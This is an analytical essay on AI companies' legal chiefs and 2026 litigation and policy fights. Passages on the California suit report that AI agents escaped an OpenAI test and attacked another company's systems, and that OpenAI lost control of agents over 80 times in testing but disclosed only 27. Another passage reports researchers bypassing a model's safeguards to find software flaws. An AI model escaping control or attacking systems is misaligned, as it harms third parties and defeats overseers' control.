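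The average of the possible outcomes understates the danger to a young company, which might not survive the worst one. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it had raised $13 billion, a fraction of the maximum award. It could have appealed, but a losing defendant normally has to post security to stop the winner from collecting during the appeal. Its fair use victory covered only training, so it did not help against the remaining claim, which was about the library.

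The authors also had reason to settle, because Anthropic might have persuaded an appeals court to undo the class action, which would have left most of them to sue alone. Some still objected that $1.5 billion was too little. It was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued the company, so a rival might conclude that piracy is affordable. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, decided that the objectors had not realistically weighed the risks of a trial. She gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and awarded the authors' lawyers $101 million of the $187.5 million they wanted, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Objectors have since filed several appeals, Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported, and some authors and publishers who opted out are suing separately.

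In August 2025, the two sides told the court they had a deal, just as Jeff Bleich was taking over from Brian Israel as Anthropic's general counsel. It is not public which of the two lawyers recommended settling. Bleich was still general counsel when the settlement received final approval, but his deputy, Aparna Sridhar, spoke for the company and said that the ruling on training "remains the law today". That is too strong, since a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, but the settlement did spare Anthropic an appeal that might have overturned the ruling.

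### What OpenAI must show its opponents

OpenAI's decision to fight the lawsuits has led to long disputes over evidence. In one, The New York Times and other news publishers asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with users' identifying details removed, to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that might be relevant, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

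In a letter asking the judge to reconsider, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers' own expert expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations, to contain relevant output. It argued that removing names would not remove medical details, trading strategies or confidential source code, and that the Times had resisted handing over 82,150 of its own logs. The publishers answered that a protective order would keep the material confidential and that many more conversations mattered, because 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use involved seeking information.

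OpenAI's privacy argument was serious, but its view of relevance was too narrow. Conversations in which ChatGPT did not copy an article can still show whether people use ChatGPT instead of a newspaper, which bears on the fair use defence. In December 2025 Wang refused to change her order, and Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and that the court did not have to choose the least intrusive method.

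Anthropic had weakened OpenAI's position with a concession in a separate suit by music publishers. It had offered five million pairs of prompts and answers without filtering them for relevance, and Wang relied on orders in that case. Latham & Watkins represented both companies. A legal chief who agrees to hand over evidence to save time can set a standard that courts apply to competitors.

The second dispute concerns two datasets that OpenAI built largely from Library Genesis, a site that distributes pirated books. OpenAI deleted them in 2022, when Jason Kwon was general counsel and the legal department was small. The authors want to know why. If staff deleted the books because they knew the copies were illegal, the infringement looks wilful and the maximum award per work rises fivefold.

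OpenAI first said it had deleted the datasets because it had stopped using them, then claimed attorney-client privilege over its reasons. In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI could not give a reason and then call it privileged. She ordered the company to hand over messages with its in-house lawyers about the deletion and to let the authors' lawyers question some of those in-house lawyers.

She also held that OpenAI had put its good faith in issue. A company accused of wilful infringement may want to tell the jury that it honestly believed it was acting lawfully. But that belief often comes from legal advice, which the other side must see to test it. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York held that a defendant who relies on such a belief gives up privilege over the advice that shaped it.

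OpenAI can reasonably argue that a defendant may say its opponents have not proved wilfulness without making any claim about its own beliefs. The same appeals court held in *In re County of Erie* (2008) that a party must rely on privileged advice to lose the privilege in this way. If every denial of wilfulness waived the privilege, nearly every defendant in a large copyright case would have to disclose its lawyers' files. OpenAI said it would appeal, and a district judge can set aside a magistrate judge's order that is contrary to law.

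### Chang's account of the job

Chang told Bloomberg Law he had about 90 lawyers by October 2025, and he leaves most of the strategy in these cases to them. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's GC Chang Shares Insights from 'Extremely Stressful' Job* (2025), he said his litigation folder gets hundreds or thousands of emails a day. He skims it every day or two, reads what seems important and asks why the team is taking a particular approach. His deputies now choose many of the outside firms, but he said his department has to "hold the reins" because it is responsible for the result.

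He moves between lawsuits, product launches, financing and regulation, depending on which is "the biggest fire". He spent weeks working only on the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. He said the strain comes less from litigation than from making dozens of decisions a week about a technology that is changing the world, without knowing which are right.

Chang also said that product teams listen to his lawyers, who are practical and will "put our foot down when we need to". The launch of Sora 2, a video app, in autumn 2025 makes his claim harder to judge. OpenAI at first required copyright owners to opt out if they did not want their characters to appear. Film studios protested, and three days later Altman announced a switch to an opt-in rule. Chang said that OpenAI had consulted rights holders beforehand and denied that the launch was a publicity stunt. His lawyers may have accepted the opt-out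 rule as a calculated risk or argued against it and lost, but the quick reversal suggests that someone badly misjudged the reaction.

### xAI as a plaintiff

While Elon Musk was pursuing his own case against OpenAI, xAI filed two more, in August and September 2025. Robert Keele had already left, so Lily Lim and then James Burnham were responsible for them. Musk had threatened the first suit on X two weeks before xAI filed it, so the idea may well have been his.

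On 25 August xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas under antitrust law. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software, and xAI argued that this gave OpenAI a huge number of user requests that it could use to improve its models, while rivals could not reach enough users to catch up. It also accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings. Apple and OpenAI replied that their agreement was not exclusive, that iPhone users could still download Grok, and that the law does not oblige Apple to integrate every chatbot.

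xAI's argument has some support from a 2024 ruling that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying to be the default on phones. Its weak point is exclusivity, especially since Apple agreed in January 2026 to use Google's Gemini models for its assistant, Siri. Judge Mark Pittman let the case go ahead in autumn 2025, which meant only that xAI could try to prove its claims.

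xAI then filed the trade-secret suit in California on 24 September, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to obtain source code and knowledge of how it built data centres so quickly. OpenAI answered that people are free to change jobs and that it did not need xAI's secrets. California law strongly protects that freedom, and an employer is not liable merely because a new recruit once copied files. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because xAI had described misconduct by former employees but not by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to file a revised version.

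### The public-harm suits of 2026

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children and misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety. In September he asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After the request, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

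Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the states filed separately but through the same counsel. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes helped users harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a claim about tests of autonomous agents. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported that Texas sued OpenAI and Altman that month.

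The eight states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Pusateri pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. These measures answer part of the case. The states must still prove that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading. Chang's department has to defend the suits in separate state courts, which have no procedure for combining them before one judge as the federal courts did with the copyright suits.

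California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November, after AI agents escaped an OpenAI test in July and attacked another company's systems. A year earlier, he had let OpenAI restructure on the condition that the nonprofit foundation kept authority over safety. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI had told his office about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

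Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and heavily edited messages. Organizations often resist broad demands, as Encode did when OpenAI sent it one. But privilege protects legal advice about an incident, not the underlying facts, so OpenAI will need another justification for withholding details of the other incidents.

He wants a court order to end the alleged practices, restitution, surrender of any profits from them, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the state's unfair competition law. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalties would come to about $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted each person OpenAI misled. The court order matters more than the penalties because it could control how OpenAI tests its models. Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" over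 a problem that every major lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That is a fair argument for a law covering the whole industry, but it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

On 12 November, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new frontier models. They argue under the same unfair competition law that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. Their evidence includes past attacks by AI agents and statements by the companies' leaders, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly".

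A private group can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the danger (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That may be enough, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The order they want is harder to obtain, because the companies can argue that a forecast of catastrophe does not prove a present violation and that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other four did not immediately respond.

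## What the legal chiefs want from government

The companies facing the nonprofits' suit can argue that legislators should decide how AI develops, but they don't all want the same laws. OpenAI wants one national set of rules. Anthropic would also prefer that, but supports state laws until Congress acts. Google and Microsoft favour rules built on companies' own safety frameworks, and xAI has sued at least three states over their AI laws. Policy executives from outside the legal departments have often spoken for the companies on these issues.

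### OpenAI's case for a national standard

In August 2024 Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. Kwon asked for "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws". He argued that national security risks were a federal matter and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

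Wiener replied that leaving would not help, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, and pointed out that Kwon had not criticised any of its provisions. He agreed that Congress should act but doubted that it would. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered only the largest models, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

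SB 53, Wiener's narrower second attempt, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Before the bill passed, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Kwon's statement that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 is accurate, but California could not have enforced the documents Lehane wanted it to accept as compliance.

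Kwon's part in policy has since grown. In July 2026 Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI to lead its Strategic Futures team, reporting to Kwon, according to The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026). The team studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs and the relationship between labs and governments. Ball has often criticised both, and that spring he was among those who filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the court docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. His appointment shows that OpenAI takes Washington seriously, but it is weak evidence of what Kwon wants from the government.

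### Anthropic's support for state transparency laws

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it too said it would prefer federal rules, but added that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Dario Amodei had already told Newsom in 2024 that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 he opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

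Anthropic argues that the leading labs already publish safety frameworks, and that a law stops any of them from quietly dropping the practice to move faster. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Established companies do sometimes favour rules that burden newcomers more than themselves, but the accusation fits SB 53 poorly because the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

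Jeff Bleich had just become general counsel when Anthropic endorsed the bill, but he was not its main advocate. He discussed legal uncertainty in AI governance on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Bleich, 2025), drawing on his time as chief legal officer of the robotaxi company Cruise. California had suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, accusing it of misrepresenting an accident, so he had seen how poor disclosure to a regulator can harm a company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's global affairs chief, reports to Daniela Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

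### Google, Microsoft and Meta on the European code

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show they are meeting those duties on transparency, copyright and safety. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

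Kent Walker announced that Google would sign the code in the hope that it would help Europeans get good AI tools. He also warned that the Act and the code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI", and objected to slow approvals, departures from European copyright law and demands that might expose trade secrets. Signing let Google press these objections as a participant while the Commission worked out how to apply the code.

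Tom Lue is responsible for making such rules workable inside Google DeepMind, where his role has combined legal advice, public policy and safety governance. In a conversation for Mayer Brown's *Leadership in the Law* (2025), he spoke about helping a company to be both bold and responsible. An executive who runs all three teams can check that researchers do what the company promises regulators. But he also has to reconcile the teams' interests when a stricter safety threshold would delay a product or weaken the company's case against a regulation.

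Brad Smith of Microsoft told Reuters it was "likely we will sign" the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Microsoft did. In 2023 he went further than most of his counterparts by proposing government licences for the most capable models and "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the power grid. His emphasis had changed by May 2025, when his Senate testimony was mostly about computing infrastructure, skills and exports.

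Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If he was right about its scope, a company could reasonably decline the extra obligations and show its compliance in another way. Meta gave up some predictability, since the Commission said it would trust signatories more. C.J. Mahoney became chief legal officer six months later, so the refusal is little evidence of his own views. But as a former deputy trade representative, he has experience of trade negotiations, which are another way to press for changes to foreign rules.

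### xAI's suits against the states

xAI has sued two states over their AI laws, although Elon Musk said in August 2024 that California should probably pass the AI safety bill SB 1047. The company filed the first case in late December 2025, less than two months after James Burnham became general counsel. It challenged AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data, and argued that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech. In April 2026 xAI sued over a 2024 Colorado law that required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending.

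The constitutional argument against the Colorado law is that a state may not dictate a model's output. The Trump administration had already complained that Colorado might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups. That complaint suits a company whose general counsel calls its product "the world's foremost truth-seeking artificial intelligence" (quoted in Bravender, 2025, *Ex-DOGE attorney joins Musk AI firm*). Colorado's best answer is that the law regulated decisions about people's jobs and loans, and that discrimination does not become protected speech because software recommends it. This answer is strong for a tool that ranks job applicants, but weaker for a general chatbot whose developer cannot foresee every use.

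No court decided between them. The Justice Department also sued, and in May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notifying consumers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits may have helped bring about the replacement, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it once. In October the state was still writing the detailed rules and had suspended enforcement, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

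xAI then sued Minnesota on 27 July over a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic nudity to a picture of a person. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argues that it restricts speech because of its content and forbids too much lawful expression along with the harmful kind. Minnesota replies that it wrote the law narrowly to stop sexual images made without consent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban* (2026).

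The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI's legal department had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that xAI requested an emergency order three days before the law took effect. xAI has appealed, and its free speech argument could still succeed.

### Anthropic's disputes with the federal government

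Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began in autumn 2025, when the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

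Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary. On 24 February 2026 he and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Secretary Pete Hegseth, who gave them three days to agree. Hegseth said that if they did not, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Bleich was general counsel at the time, but his advice is not public.

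The government argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Michael pointed out that Anthropic could change the model's weights and guardrails, and he feared that the company might disable its software. He also cited an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which Anthropic called a misunderstanding. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may decline the government's business but cannot supply a critical system and keep control over its lawful use.

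Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. It sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned review under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a hearing before penalising it. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the two restrictions were in place. The restrictions were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them or see how the department used Claude. Lin also noted that Hegseth had treated the company as essential to national security when he threatened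 to use the Defense Production Act, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling 2–1 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. It also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and argued that the law does not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

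Henderson has the better reading. Every developer changes a model's behaviour through training, so the majority's definition would let a secretary exclude almost any AI supplier that disagreed about terms. The government had conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models of its kind. The Pentagon has a stronger case when it comes to choosing what to buy, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose another vendor. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain too.

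For now, Lin's ruling blocks one designation, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the other in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, saying that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

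The export dispute was shorter. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company shut the models down for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them. That was a real security concern, but a ban based on nationality did not address misuse by Americans.

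The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable returned to general use, and a group of approved US organisations regained access to Mythos, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the order. Anthropic accepted that government should be able "to block unsafe deployments", but wanted a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

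### Whether state laws fragment the market

Kwon's objection to a patchwork of state laws has some basis. New York's RAISE Act, which followed California's frontier AI law, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Connecticut now makes employers disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. Lawyers have to interpret each law, and dozens more could follow.

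But a developer can meet both reporting deadlines by keeping to the shorter one, and Connecticut's rule applies to employers. The laws aimed at frontier developers are few and similar. Companies that use AI to hire or lend face more varied rules, so the complaint is stronger coming from them than from OpenAI. The states' defenders can also point out that Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI.

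The White House has tried to block state AI laws without a new federal statute. Federal law can normally override, or preempt, state law only through a statute or an agency using powers that Congress gave it. Trump's executive order of December 2025 therefore could not cancel any state law. It created a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband funds from those with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed the law named in the proposal, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. EPIC argues that the commission has no such power.

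The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The later bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is most of what SB 53 covers. In November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which the federal rule would replace weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, Broadband Breakfast reported. A floor would suit Anthropic's position better than OpenAI's, since any state could still add requirements. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That improves Trahan's chances, though Trump could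 veto any bill that passes.

OpenAI could strengthen its case by naming two state requirements that conflict, or by publishing what it spends on duplicate compliance. If duplicate compliance meant only a few extra filings a year, the patchwork of state laws would be a poor reason to remove the only binding rules that many of these companies face in the United States.

### Whether voluntary commitments hold

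Walker and Smith were both at the White House in July 2023 when seven companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights and share information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies that had signed by then on what they had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. For protecting weights, the average was only 17%. This figure probably understates what the companies do, since they may have good reason to keep their security measures secret, but that secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the promise.

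Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A year later Anthropic removed a commitment to pause training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that pausing alone would do little good while competitors continued. Both companies announced the changes and may have had sound reasons. But a promise gives little protection if it lapses when rivals press ahead, since that is the situation it was meant for.

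The case for voluntary frameworks is that companies can revise them faster than legislators can amend a statute, and that they do sometimes delay releases. In June 2026, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. Trump had just set up a voluntary scheme under which officials could examine new models for up to 30 days before release. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a rival's models offline, so it had reason to fear refusing.

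SB 53 combines the two approaches. A developer writes its own framework, but California can penalise it for breaking the framework or misleading the public about it. The developer may still weaken its promises if it publishes and explains the change. A $1 million penalty is small for a company that can raise billions, although a public finding that it lied about safety might harm it far more.

The best test would be to compare companies' internal records with what they disclosed, before and after the law took effect in January 2026. California's suit against OpenAI may bring out some of those records, including details of the losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state but not to the public. If those incidents were as serious as the ones it published, they would be strong evidence against leaving disclosure to the companies, but if they were trivial, OpenAI could fairly say that it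 had judged correctly what to publish.
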